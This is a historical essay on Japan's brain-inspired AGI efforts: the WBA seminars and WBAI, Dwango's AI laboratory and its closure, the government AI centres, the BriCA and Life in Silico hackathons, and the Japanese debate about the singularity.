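The three founders of WBA held open seminars to bring neuroscientists and engineers together. About 100 people came to the first, on 19 December 2013, to hear the founders explain their plans. The second, six weeks later, drew about 250, and most later ones drew about 200. Based on the figures in Ichisugi's 2023 slides, attendance at the first nine seminars averaged 180, nine times the membership of the AGI reading group. By October 2017, the seminar's Facebook group had more than 4,300 members.

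The organisers usually chose subjects relevant to both fields. At the second seminar, Ichisugi compared the neocortex with deep learning, and Ko Sakai of the University of Tsukuba described models of how the visual cortex separates a shape from its background. Seiya Tokui, from the start-up Preferred Infrastructure, reported on the state of deep learning, and Yamakawa led a panel discussion. In April 2014 the speakers compared the hippocampus with SLAM, a technique that lets a robot map a place while working out its own position on the map. Later seminars dealt with decision-making, emotion and learning from sequences.

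In slides from May 2015, Ichisugi wrote that a year and a half of the seminars had given him the personal impression that there was no major obstacle to imitating the architecture of the whole brain. He still considered the neocortex the biggest bottleneck, and planned to spend the next two years on BESOM, his model of it. He hoped for results that would lead to practical use in five to ten years.

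The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) followed in August 2015, with Yamakawa as chair and Matsuo as a vice-chair. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) described it as a non-profit that supports research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities through study of the brain's entire architecture. Its mission was to promote the open development of whole brain architecture and make human-friendly AGI a public good, and it aimed to achieve AGI by about 2030.

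Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that a brain-based design would suit this mission. Many developers could contribute parts to a shared platform, so it would be hard for any one of them to claim the result. He also expected a machine that resembled the brain to behave more like people and share more of their values. Ichisugi was more worried, and his 2014 paper proposed safety measures.

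Neither of Yamakawa's hopes follows from the design alone. A company could train a private system on an open platform, and people disagree about values even though they all have human brains.

### Success without a map of the brain

Developers have since built very capable general models without following the brain's layout. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) attribute the advances in large language models to transformers, a type of neural network, and to training on the simple task of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The success of these models is the most serious objection to WBA, because it removes the main reason to think engineers needed a map of the brain to reach generality.

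Ichisugi conceded much of this. In a 2023 list of what had changed in ten years, he wrote that self-described brain-inspired AI had failed, naming Jeff Hawkins, Demis Hassabis and Bengio, while methods with little resemblance to the brain, including transformers and language models, had succeeded. He suggested that the brain-inspired researchers had not understood both the brain and AI deeply enough, which may be true but could explain almost any failure.

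Ichisugi's own research had also slowed. In 2013 he considered it almost certain that the neocortex was a kind of Bayesian network. By 2023 he wrote that it "probably" was, and reported that research on such models had stopped because they were hard to simulate on a large scale. In early 2014 a BESOM-style network identified about 92% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 88% for a very simple method and more than 99% for the best deep networks. For a later prototype, he devised a task in which an agent must strike a shell with a stone and eat the nut inside. He wrote the agent's rules by hand to show what it would eventually have to learn for itself.

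Neuroscience contributed to the technology that overtook WBA. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based the Neocognitron, a forerunner of deep image networks, on what scientists then knew about the visual cortex. Rao and colleagues describe next-token prediction as a form of predictive coding, an increasingly popular theory of how the brain works. WBA's founders also wanted engineers to copy the arrangement of the brain's regions, but language models have come very far without it.

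The brain's architecture could still serve a more modest purpose, which is to improve systems that already work. Rao and colleagues propose adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory to today's models to make them safer, easier to interpret and more like people. Ichisugi had assigned similar functions to the basal ganglia, which select actions, and the hippocampus, which stores memories.

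It is also uncertain how well deep learning represents the neocortex. Ichisugi noted in 2023 that scientists don't think the brain uses backpropagation, the procedure that trains deep networks. A deep network might therefore resemble the neocortex in its layers but not in how it learns. If so, connecting it to other modules according to the brain's wiring might not reproduce what the brain does.

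The approach needed people who understood both fields, but few did. Ichisugi had complained of an overwhelming shortage in 2013 and still thought it undeniable ten years later. WBAI responded by preparing a "brain reference architecture", a description of the brain's structure and probable functions that engineers could use without being neuroscientists. In September 2023, eight years after WBAI's founding, its *BRAロードマップ* (2023) offered supporters a draft roadmap for completing WBA by this method.

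WBAI remains active. In *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, Yamakawa (2026) invited nominations that April for a 50,000-yen prize for contributions to brain-inspired AGI and announced an 11th WBA symposium for later in the year. One of the 2025 winners, Meysam Hashemi, helped develop a "virtual brain twin" based on a patient's own brain wiring, which is closer to medicine than to AGI. Another, Aran Nayebi, used embodied agents and whole-brain data to study natural intelligence. Yamakawa told applicants that their research could be the key to advancing brain-inspired AI, but he didn't discuss language models or the 2030 goal.

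Some investors outside Japan also still see promise in studying the brain. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, describes a company that wants to build AI that learns continuously and uses far less power than language models. The company argues for studying the brain on grounds of efficiency, an argument that would hold even if the brain were only one of several routes to general intelligence.

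## Dwango's laboratory and the money behind AGI research

In early 2014 the founders of whole brain architecture had a popular seminar series but no laboratory. Dwango, the company that runs the Japanese video-sharing site Niconico, gave them one. Dwango's chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, had become interested in AI through shogi, a Japanese game related to chess.

According to a profile on Kyoto University's website, Kawakami graduated there in engineering in 1991, founded Dwango in 1997 and began working on Niconico in 2006. The profile also lists him as an "apprentice producer" at the animation company Studio Ghibli.

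### The shogi matches

Shogi is harder for computers than chess because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so the game doesn't get simpler as it goes on. Dwango matched professional players against programs in a series called Den'ōsen and broadcast the games on Niconico.

Dwango's Den'ōsen matches began in January 2012, when the program Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Dwango had held them since 2010, but he may have been thinking of a match that the Information Processing Society of Japan arranged in October 2010, in which the program Akara beat Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading woman player. In spring 2013 five active professionals played a program each, and the programs won three games, lost one and drew one. A year later the programs won four out of five. The professionals won the 2015 series by three games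 to two, but in 2017 the program Ponanza won both its games against Amahiko Sato, who held one of the game's highest titles, and Dwango ended the series.

According to Yamakawa, Kawakami saw that the professionals were finding it harder and harder to win, and this and his experience as a manager made him think about opening an AI laboratory. He then attended the third WBA seminar in 2014, probably the April one on the hippocampus and robot mapping. If so, he went within weeks of the programs' 4–1 victory. He liked the approach, and Yamakawa received an offer to run a laboratory.

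Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that he had also studied shogi players' intuition, working on brain experiments with RIKEN, a national research institute, from about 2007, while he was at Fujitsu. In a January 2017 lecture, he explained that a professional grasps a position at a glance, thinks of a few promising moves and reads ahead only from those. A program lacks this intuition and examines far more moves instead.

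The matches were a poor guide to AGI, because they showed only how quickly narrow systems could overtake people at one task.

Yamakawa dates the laboratory's founding to October 2014, and as its director he is the best source. Some accounts give November, perhaps because the news became public then. Dwango and the publisher Kadokawa also joined under a new holding company that October, according to Wikipedia's *Dwango (company)*.

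### An investment without early profit

Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the laboratory began as a long-term investment and was not looking for profit. Even in 2017 he described AGI as a technical goal that did not directly produce economic benefits. In 2014 he and his colleagues expected AI to advance, but not as explosively as it did.

In 2015 he said the laboratory's purpose was to leave behind AI that would help the next generation, for example by finding better responses to climate change and food shortages. Kawakami's profile is more commercial and lists AI among the fields in which he was developing new businesses. The two descriptions are compatible if Kawakami was willing to wait for a commercial return.

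One economic argument for waiting was that a good enough general product displaces specialised ones. Yamakawa made this argument in his 2017 lecture, as JST had earlier, and compared AGI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the transistor. The argument suits a government better than a company, because a country benefits from a general technology whoever sells it, but Dwango would have needed to earn money from its own research.

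Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho in 2015 that people put Google's research and development budget at more than 1 trillion yen, then about $8 billion. Google could afford this because better AI made its advertising more accurate, which brought in more money to spend on AI. Japan had not produced internet companies whose profits rose so directly with progress in AI, and he thought this put the country at a disadvantage.

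He also worried that Japanese companies would rely too much on carefully hand-built technology. A company could once get ahead by perfecting face recognition, but specialising in one area gave less of an advantage after deep learning made it possible to recognise objects of all kinds. He expected the same to happen in robot control, where Japan was strong, and thought that companies overtaken this way would be unable to catch up.

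Dwango had no source of income comparable to Google's advertising, and research on AGI would not improve Niconico for years, if ever. The laboratory therefore depended heavily on Kawakami's patience.

Dwango also supported narrow AI, which gave quicker results. According to Matsuo Lab's *collaborative research*, Dwango developed a Go program called DeepZenGo with the laboratory and the Nihon Ki-in, the professional Go association. In November 2016 the program played the veteran champion Cho Chikun in a Go version of Den'ōsen, a match the laboratory also reported in a notice about its AI course. Cho won two games to one.

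### What the laboratory did

Yamakawa said the laboratory worked on AGI in "small teams". He gave no headcount or budget, and neither figure seems to be public. The laboratory's staff included Yamakawa and Arakawa.

At first the laboratory mainly promoted AGI and brought its researchers together. Yamakawa called it a flagship for attracting talented people and working with universities. Its staff presented early results at SIG-AGI's meetings and helped with the General AI Challenge, a contest run by the Czech company GoodAI. The laboratory also discussed the risk of human extinction on its website, an unusual subject for a company laboratory.

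One of its research subjects was intuitive physics, the understanding of the physical world that children develop from birth without being taught. For example, a small child learns that a cup pushed off a table will fall. Josh Tenenbaum's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started this research. Yamakawa thought that an AI would have to acquire such knowledge the way a child does in order to grow up as a person does.

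Yamakawa also gave a more practical reason in his lecture, using the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, that gets stranded. Its designers can program the cleaning efficiently by hand, but they can't foresee every way it might get stuck. He wanted designers to keep building special methods for routine work and to use general intelligence for the exceptions. This is a more modest use for AGI than solving climate change, and a company could sell it sooner.

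The laboratory also worked on designs based on the connectome, the map of connections in a brain. Engineers can join machine-learning modules in so many ways that they are unlikely to find a good combination by trial and error. Yamakawa proposed using the connectome to narrow the options, starting with the coarsest possible model and adding detail only where necessary.

Yamakawa modelled this on Fukushima's Neocognitron, which repeats in layers a small unit based on two types of cell in the visual cortex. He wanted to extend the method to the whole brain. Researchers would first find a standard learning unit for the neocortex that could handle attention and movement as well as recognition. They would then connect copies of it according to the connectome, taking account of the neocortex's six layers. This was still a plan in 2017 because nobody had found the standard unit.

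Yamakawa also explained in the lecture what he hoped to gain by joining the modules. He divided each piece of knowledge into its content and the conditions under which it applies. A trained network learns both from data, so it has trouble detecting whether its knowledge still applies in a situation unlike its examples. In a collection of narrow systems, each needs its own copy of any common sense the tasks share, and what one learns doesn't improve the others. Yamakawa's ideal AGI would store general knowledge once and use it to decide where more specific knowledge applied. He asked whether anyone could build such a hierarchy, but had no method for building one.

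Yamakawa ran both the laboratory and WBAI, but they had different roles. WBAI maintained shared tools, such as the simulated world Life in Silico, and organised a community of volunteers. The laboratory supported WBAI and did its own research, much of it openly on WBAI's platform. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that private use of WBAI might lead it away from its goal of AGI for everyone's benefit, which is a good reason to keep the non-profit separate from a company.

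Dwango therefore paid for work that its competitors could use. In his lecture slides, Yamakawa encouraged companies to bring the results of open development in-house to become more competitive. The arrangement suited WBAI's mission but made it harder for Dwango to recover its money.

### The government's AI centres

The Japanese government began spending on AI at about the same time, on a much larger scale and mostly for other purposes. Three ministries each set up a centre. The economy ministry established the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) in May 2015 at AIST, the national laboratory where Ichisugi worked. The science ministry followed in April 2016 with the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) at RIKEN. A year later the communications ministry combined its existing groups on translation, language and the brain into a third centre.

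AIRC started with 33 researchers and 77 people in all, which its director, Jun'ichi Tsujii, described as a small household in *AIRC at AIST and AI application in Patent Management* (2016). Even then, it was probably far larger than Dwango's laboratory. By September 2017 AIRC had 438 people, according to Tsujii's *The Next Phase of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), but that total includes students, visiting academics and staff on loan from companies. The figure of 98 researchers, 30 of them with joint posts, gives a better idea of its size.

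It also had public money for equipment. Tsujii reproduces a ministry slide that lists 19.5 billion yen, roughly $180 million, in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2016 for research facilities, including mock factories and care homes where researchers could collect data and test their systems. A computer called ABCI, planned for 2018, was to have about 15 times the deep-learning performance of the one AIRC had just started using.

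Tsujii thought that Japanese universities were good at pursuing one subject in depth but bad at bringing different specialists together. He had worked at the University of Tokyo and Microsoft's research laboratory, and wanted AIRC to have Microsoft's concentration of people and technology. WBA's founders faced a similar problem in bringing specialists together, but had only seminars and volunteers to address it.

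The two men disagreed about where Japan's opportunity lay. Tsujii expected AI to become more specialised as it spread. A translation program needs different vocabulary for a hospital, a hotel and a patent office, and hospitals and manufacturers hold data that the large internet companies don't have. He argued that Japan could compete by adapting AI to such settings. Yamakawa expected general systems to overtake specialised ones. The later success of language models, which handle translation along with many other tasks, supports Yamakawa's prediction. But companies with enormous budgets built the leading models, so his worry about investment was justified too.

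AIRC's results reflected Tsujii's priorities. Its researchers built a robot that learned to fold towels from a few demonstrations, and a program that found 85% of suspicious areas in breast ultrasound examinations. They also listed "next-generation brain-like AI" among their basic research goals, and Yamakawa was a visiting researcher there from 2015. Brain-inspired work therefore had some state support, but AGI was not AIRC's purpose.

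RIKEN's centre did more basic research. In a 2017 column for the Information Processing Society of Japan, its director, Masashi Sugiyama, wrote that its tasks included explaining how deep learning works and finding new principles for machine learning. The others were to speed up science, help with problems such as disasters and ageing infrastructure, study AI's effects on society, and train specialists. One of the centre's three research groups has *han'yō* ("general-purpose") in its name. The word also appears in the Japanese term for AGI, but in the group's name it refers to basic methods that are useful in many applications.

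Both centres have lasted. *Annual Report FY2024* (2025) describes the work of RIKEN's centre, and *Research Teams Information* lists an award at a 2026 conference on language processing among AIRC's latest news.

### The end of the laboratory

Dwango's laboratory lasted about five years. Yamakawa directed it from 2014 to 2019 and joined Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo in the summer of 2019, according to Shimizu's *Activity Report for 2019* (2019). Papers at JSAI's conference that June still listed the Dwango laboratory as an affiliation, but authors submit papers months in advance. The laboratory probably closed in the first half of 2019. Dwango does not seem to have announced an exact date or a reason.

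Money is a plausible explanation for the laboratory's closure. In February 2019 the holding company reorganised and made Dwango a direct subsidiary of Kadokawa. Kawakami stepped down as the holding company's president that month, after poor results at Dwango. An investment that depended on one executive's patience would have been easy to cut, but no available document connects the closure to these events.

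Dwango kept the AI research closest to its business, in an existing unit called Dwango Media Village. The unit's researchers had developed a way to animate imaginary creatures using reinforcement learning, which Dwango (2018) announced before a computer graphics conference. In *Technology/Development*, the company now describes the unit's work as machine learning for its services, including comment analysis and video recommendations. The unit also experiments with mahjong programs and voice conversion.

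In Matsuo's laboratory, Yamakawa began working on world models, in which a system learns from experience how its surroundings behave, independently of any particular task. This was close to the laboratory's work on intuitive physics. By 2026 he was a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo with a visiting post at RIKEN, according to NII's researcher database entry *Yamakawa Hiroshi*. The keywords for research he has led include an editorial system for the brain reference architecture, so he continued the work on whole brain architecture without Dwango.

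## The hackathons and the shared software

Between September 2015 and September 2017, WBAI and Dwango's laboratory held at least four hackathons, events where teams write software together, usually over a few days. The organisers hoped volunteers would build parts of a brain-like system. The parts would fit together only if everyone used the same software, so the organisers developed BriCA, which connects machine-learning modules, and Life in Silico, a simulated world in which an agent can learn.

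### How BriCA connects modules

Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, described a prototype of BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture). They had found that existing robot operating systems generally handled nested modules poorly and that existing data-analysis tools were poorly suited to real-time processing. The BriCA prototype did not yet support nested modules.

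A module in BriCA is a program with input ports, output ports, an internal state and an update interval. Developers can put any learning method inside it. A connection carries a vector, or list of numbers, from one module's output port to another's input port. Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that neurons communicate by how often they fire. If the brain consists of modules, a list of firing rates should describe whatever passes between two of them, even when the program inside each module does not resemble a network of neurons.

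Each time a module runs, it copies the latest values from the output ports that feed it, computes results from those values and its internal state, and keeps the results in a temporary store. It then moves them to its own output ports. Other modules can't read the results until this last step, so many modules can compute at once without reading each other's incomplete results.

A scheduler controls when each module runs. If a vision module updates every 50 milliseconds and a movement module every 10, the movement module runs five times for each new picture, reading the same values from the vision module each time. The scheduler can follow a real clock, which a robot needs, or a simulated one, which can be paused for slow calculations.

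Takahashi and colleagues also worked out how fast the signals had to travel. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so the team took a millisecond as the brain's shortest step and allowed a delay of 1% of that, or 10 microseconds. The prototype passed an empty message within a single program in about 0.1 microseconds, while systems that pass messages between separate programs generally took tens or hundreds of microseconds. The team estimated that a whole brain would need about 100,000 processor cores, all exchanging signals within the 10-microsecond limit, and thought this somewhat demanding for the hardware ordinarily available in 2015.

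In a small first demonstration, the developers ran CITTA, a learning-agent design that Yamakawa had published in 1998, on BriCA in a maze like those in dungeon-exploring computer games. The agent reads its current state, works out an intention that should bring it closer to its goal, puts that intention on top of a stack and acts on it. The maze paused until the agent finished each decision, so the demonstration hardly tested BriCA's timing. It also didn't combine several learning modules, which the platform was built to do.

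Joining modules raises a problem that better software can't remove. When one module learns, its outputs change, and a second module that had learned to use the old outputs may stop working. The brain seems to reduce this problem by developing in order, with lower visual areas settling before higher ones. Takahashi and colleagues therefore wanted BriCA to support training curricula, which would set the order in which modules learn, but they had not built this part.

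### What the hackathons were supposed to show

BriCA was a tool for testing the main hypothesis behind whole brain architecture. Takahashi and colleagues divided this hypothesis into three claims: that the brain consists of separable modules, that a known learning method can do the job of each module, and that the combination can do things no single module can. They called the third claim "non-additivity".

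They regarded all three as open. For example, the neocortex has about 200 million columns of cells, and each connects to roughly 60,000 others. If the wiring were random, a signal could get from almost any column to any other in about two steps, and engineers would have no obvious modules to copy. But anatomists find distinct areas and organs at several scales, which supports the idea of modules.

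The paper made very confident claims on other matters. It gave the project's aim as completing AGI early and in Japan, and described deep learning as having essentially solved the frame problem and symbol grounding. A year earlier, the survey by Arakawa and colleagues had listed both as obstacles to AGI. Arakawa and Yamakawa co-wrote both papers.

Some evidence for non-additivity came from programs that captioned photographs by passing the output of an image network to a language network, but these joined only two learners. Takahashi and colleagues did not count DeepMind's Atari program as modular, because the reinforcement learning was part of the neural network itself. They wanted several examples of two modules, or preferably three or more, joined as they are in the brain and doing something that a single module could hardly do alone. They announced a public hackathon to help produce such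 examples.

### September 2015: place cells

The first hackathon took place in September 2015, a month after WBAI was founded. Hokkaido University's *Student Awards* (2015) records that Takeshi Itoh, a fifth-year medical student, received the WBAI award on 23 September for "Curiosity-based exploration using place cell".

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mostly when an animal is in a particular spot, so a group of them works as a map. They suit a hackathon well because neuroscientists know what the cells do and an engineer can code that behavior in a few lines.

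The title suggests a combination of two modules, a map and a learner that seeks out new places. In a simple version, the agent might start in an empty room with no place cells, though the winners may have built theirs differently. Wherever no existing cell responds strongly, the agent creates a new one centred on that spot. A cell's activity falls off with distance as exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance from the centre and *σ* is the cell's width. With a width of 20 centimetres, activity is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 20 centimetres and 0.01 at 60.

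The second module uses reinforcement learning, and its reward is high where the place cells barely fire. The agent therefore heads for unfamiliar ground, where it creates more cells. As the map fills up, the reward shrinks until the agent gains nothing by exploring. The mapping module needs this curiosity reward to move the agent, and the reinforcement learner needs the map to tell which places are new. Without the map, the learner would have no reward to learn from in a room with no food. This is a very small example of the kind of result Takahashi and colleagues had asked for.

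Itoh presented the work with Ayaka Kato and Jumpei Ukita in Lyon on 7 November, at BICA, a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. They had renamed it "Modeling the Development of Place Cells in Hippocampus", which puts more emphasis on the neuroscience. They had ten minutes in WBAI's programme for the session, between a talk by Takahashi on open platforms and a panel discussion on whether whole brain architecture was a kind of whole brain simulation. BriCA had its own talk that morning, according to the conference timetable (BICA, 2015). The students reached an international audience about six weeks after the hackathon, though in a session that WBAI had organised.

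### Life in Silico and the April 2016 hackathon

BriCA could connect an agent's modules, but the agent also needed an environment to learn in. Nakamura and Yamakawa (2016) argued in *A Game-Engine-Based Learning Environment Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* that research on general systems requires varied and realistic environments. Video game engines could by then produce realistic three-dimensional worlds at low cost. The paper's framework, Life in Silico (LIS), placed agents with learning algorithms in such a world.

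In a system of this kind, the engine sends the agent an image from a virtual camera, and the agent chooses an action. The engine then simulates the result and sends back a new image and any reward. Researchers can set a different task by editing the virtual world, which is much cheaper than building a robot.

Several years after Dwango's researchers saw the advantage of game engines, DeepMind made a similar choice and turned to Unity, a general-purpose engine, to make a wider range of worlds. Many researchers had been using worlds made from a single existing game, such as DeepMind's own environment based on Quake III Arena. DeepMind (2020) described that environment as excellent for learning to navigate but poor for learning how objects move and affect each other.

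Dwango's laboratory held a hackathon on LIS in April 2016, and about 150 people took part. In *AGI in Japan, 2016*, Arakawa (2016) called it a great success based on the attendance, but didn't describe anything the participants made. The WBA seminars usually drew slightly more people, but attendees only had to listen, so getting nearly as many to work with an unfamiliar research tool is more impressive.

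Nakamura and Yamakawa hoped that people who weren't experts would play with LIS and eventually do research as a hobby. They wrote that AGI research might suddenly speed up if it became popular in this way, which they called the "democratization of AGI". Their paper's subtitle was "Toward Democratic AGI".

The hope had some basis, since an amateur with a cheap game engine could now run experiments that had once required a robotics laboratory. But an easy tool doesn't provide ideas for designing a general system, or the neuroscience knowledge that WBA needed. Amateurs might have produced many small agents without bringing the full design closer to completion.

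### Why WBAI changed course in 2016

WBAI first planned to work mainly with researchers. By Arakawa's account, it couldn't find enough of them in Japan in 2015, so it looked for collaborators abroad. Arakawa's *AGI in Japan, 2015* reports that after SIG-AGI's founding symposium that September, its members and guests discussed working together on open AGI research and setting up an international body for it. The groups involved included WBAI and Goertzel's OpenCog.

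OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit intended as an alternative to AGI development by companies such as Google. Arakawa wrote that its arrival "supposedly" ended the talks, which suggests that nobody formally called them off. A new group would have had trouble competing for attention with OpenAI, which already had well-known researchers and wealthy backers.

People at WBAI also feared that DeepMind would soon achieve AGI by a method somewhat like their own, while WBAI was still following a long-term plan. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Arakawa wrote a memo called "A Scenario in which DeepMind will realize AGI by 2018". The prospect of being overtaken must have been especially discouraging for a project that had hoped to complete AGI early in Japan. DeepMind did not achieve AGI by 2018, but it was reasonable to fear that a richer organisation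 would overtake WBAI.

The April hackathon had shown that many engineers would give up their free time to work on AGI, and WBAI "veered", as Arakawa put it, towards these hobbyists. It put more effort into popularising new AI techniques and created a development community called SIG-WBA. Hobbyists were a sensible choice because WBAI could reach them without much money, but the change also meant that it would spend more of its time explaining other people's advances.

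### July 2016: predicting the next image

The July 2016 hackathon fitted the new policy. Its subject was PredNet, a recent design from David Cox's group at Harvard described in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016).

PredNet is a deep network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. It follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and mainly processes the errors. Each layer of the network predicts its input, subtracts the prediction from the actual input, and passes the difference to the layer above, which tries to predict it. Higher layers also send information down, which helps the lower ones predict better. During training, the network adjusts its connections to reduce the errors.

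The method is practical for amateurs because nobody has to label the training data. The next frame of a video shows whether the prediction was right. The method also suited WBAI's plan, because PredNet was a plausible candidate for the standard neocortical unit that Yamakawa wanted, at least for vision, though not yet for planning or movement.

WBAI probably counts the July event as its second hackathon. Arakawa's review of 2016 credits WBAI with a "second annual hackathon" that year and says WBAI itself held the July event. He attributes the apparently better-known April event to Dwango's laboratory, which he calls an affiliated private organisation. He gives no date with the phrase "second annual hackathon", so he may have meant another event later in the year.

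### September 2017: the hippocampus

The hackathon of 16 to 18 September 2017 was about the hippocampus, the region that the first winners had modelled. The topic suited a group that wanted to combine modules, because a model of the hippocampus is of little use until a developer connects it to modules for vision and action.

*The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) reports that WBA researchers later used a new design method to identify where path integration takes place in the entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus. Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a familiar room in the dark. Researchers had also begun a probabilistic model of the hippocampus and its neighbouring areas.

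### People, code and papers

The hackathons were most successful at attracting people. They gave students a way into a field in which few Japanese professors could train them, and at least three of those students presented their work abroad. It is harder to say how many of the 150 people at the April event learned enough to continue. In a weekend or so of programming, few of them could have learned both the neuroscience and the machine learning that WBA required.

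The organisers also produced usable code. BriCA had reached version 1 by October 2016, and Itaya and colleagues (2016) presented its core ideas in *BriCA*, a paper at an international conference on neural networks. LIS had stronger competition, as Google, OpenAI and GoodAI all released their own learning environments in 2016. Arakawa welcomed them because WBAI could use them too, but he noted that WBAI needed people just to try them out.

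The talks at the same conference are a fair sample of the group's academic output. The programme from APNNS, the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society, lists ten talks in two sessions on whole brain architecture. Five had authors from WBAI or Dwango's laboratory: two on the general approach, one each on BriCA and LIS, and one on a network model of working memory. Ichisugi and Ichise contributed to two more. The rest ranged from a robot that reaches for objects to a quantum theory of the brain. Judging by the titles, none of the ten came from a hackathon, so the hackathons seem to have done more to introduce people to the software than to produce published research.

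In December 2016 Arakawa admitted that WBAI had yet to develop the basic architecture that was meant to be the core of its approach and attract researchers and engineers. The admission is credible because he was an insider with every reason to present WBAI's work favorably. The lack of an architecture also explains the limits of the hackathons. Volunteers could build a model of the hippocampus or train a network to predict video, but WBAI had no overall design specifying what each part should send to the others. BriCA could carry the signals, but it did not define what they should mean.

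### Work on the missing core

Dwango's laboratory and WBAI then tried to derive the design from maps of the brain's wiring. Mizutani and colleagues proposed a first version based on the mouse brain in 2017. The work was still at an early stage in 2018, when Hayami, Negishi and colleagues were sorting the cortex's connections into top-down and bottom-up ones in *Top-down and bottom-up classification between areas in mouse cerebral cortex*.

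By 2021 Yamakawa had concluded that large regions such as the neocortex, hippocampus and basal ganglia were too coarse a guide for reproducing what the brain does. WBAI's basic diagram had shown the brain at about that level, but he now wanted developers to work from much smaller units, each made up of neurons of the same type in the same place.

WBAI's brain reference architecture consists of two linked diagrams. One shows the brain's small circuits and their connections, and the other gives each circuit a possible role in a computer program. In the basal ganglia, for example, one group of neurons corresponds to a component that calculates the value of each action. The dopamine signal corresponds to the error in the program's prediction of reward, which the program uses to correct itself.

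Nobody knows what each circuit does in most of the brain. Yamakawa's method is to choose a region and decide what it does as a whole, then list as many ways as possible of dividing that function among its circuits. Researchers reject any division that conflicts with evidence from neuroscience, psychology or evolution. Several may remain, and Yamakawa would keep rival hypotheses in the database if each passed inspection. Programmers would then have a design to follow, though it might not match the brain.

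The method also deals with a problem that Takahashi and colleagues noticed in 2015, that one module's learning can upset another's. Developers first build the whole system from simple components that follow fixed rules and don't learn. They then gradually replace these with learning modules, checking that the system still behaves as the design requires.

The components were still not general enough. A component written for one task is usually not much use for another, even if both versions represent the same part of the brain. Yamakawa proposed merging such components, using the shared diagram to show which ones belonged together. In 2021 this was still a plan, and BriCA was by then only one of several platforms he suggested for running the result, alongside the widely used TensorFlow and PyTorch.

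## How the singularity was debated in Japan

The singularity had an earlier and larger audience in Japan than AGI research did. In September 2012, ten months before the AGI reading group first met, Fujitsu held a symposium on the singularity. Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu's research laboratories, helped edit the contributions for JSAI's journal, which published them in May 2013.

According to Dentsu-ho, the idea of the singularity had strongly shaped the 30-year vision that SoftBank, a telecommunications company, released in 2010. Otherwise, only scattered researchers and engineers had discussed it.

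### The symposium and "coevolution"

Yamakawa, Wagatsuma and Yoshida (2013), who edited the feature for the journal, called it "Singularity Age: Coevolution with Superhuman Intelligence". The Japanese subtitle is closer to "together with intelligence that is overtaking people".

The contents page of JSAI (2013) lists a varied group of contributors. Kunio Yonenaga, the shogi champion who had lost to Bonkras, wrote "Who Lost to a Computer. Be That As It May…". Neil Jacobstein came from Singularity University, a Californian school that Kurzweil had co-founded, and Elizabeth Churchill came from Yahoo! Research. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka wrote about Eastern and Western knowledge.

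There was also a three-part discussion. In *Origin of Singularity*, William Dutton of the Oxford Internet Institute and Takashi Maeno of Keio University considered why people had tried to create AI at all. Hiroyuki Iida, a computer scientist who studies games, joined them to discuss the essential difference between a brain and a computer. Jacobstein and Churchill then took part in *The Future of Singularity*, about how people and computers might evolve together.

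Judging by the titles, the main point of dispute was the difference between brains and computers. If there is no essential difference, machines need only more speed and better programs to overtake people, but otherwise faster machines may never be enough. Joi Ito, who sent a video message for that part of the discussion, later firmly rejected the singularity, calling it "a religion" in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*.

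None of the titles in the feature mentions danger or control, although Yamakawa's closing report covered two AGI conferences, one of them about AGI's impact. The word "coevolution" is also comforting. Flowers and bees can coevolve because they change at similar speeds, but the singularity is supposed to happen because machines improve far faster than people. People could keep up only by merging with the machines, as Kurzweil expected.

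### Matsuda's "2045 problem"

Takuya Matsuda, the astrophysicist who wrote for JSAI's AGI issue, did the most to popularize the singularity. Dentsu-ho credits his book on the "2045 problem" with starting serious discussion for general readers and spreading the term. Matsuda says the book came out in 2013, but Dentsu-ho gives the year as 2012.

Matsuda's argument starts with natural resources. In *技術的特異点*, a short article for a science museum, Matsuda (2012) expected the world's population to reach 9 or 10 billion by the middle of the century. He wrote that the earth's resources could not last if people in China and India came to live as people do in Japan, America and Europe.

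Matsuda (2014) took this further in *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, a paper for JSAI's 2014 convention. He argued that fossil fuels and minerals had made humanity rich and would run out within decades. He dismissed a sustainable society based on renewable energy as a dream because, in his view, the universe and human society are dynamic systems that can't stay in a steady state. He concluded that civilisation must either advance or collapse. By the end of the century, he wrote, people would have returned to a stone age, become something more than human, or possibly died out. He saw the singularity as the turning point on the way to becoming more than human.

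The step from "dynamic" to "no steady state" doesn't work. A river is dynamic, but it can keep the same level for years because as much water flows in as flows out. Even if Matsuda were right about resources, he would have shown only that people need a technological rescue, not that one will come. The argument does explain why he could find the singularity frightening and still want it, since he thought the alternative was collapse.

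Matsuda took his dates from Kurzweil, who predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test and become conscious in about 2029, and that the singularity would follow in about 2045. Kurzweil based both dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which extends the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip to technology in general and to the evolution of the universe. Matsuda advised readers not to take 2029 too literally.

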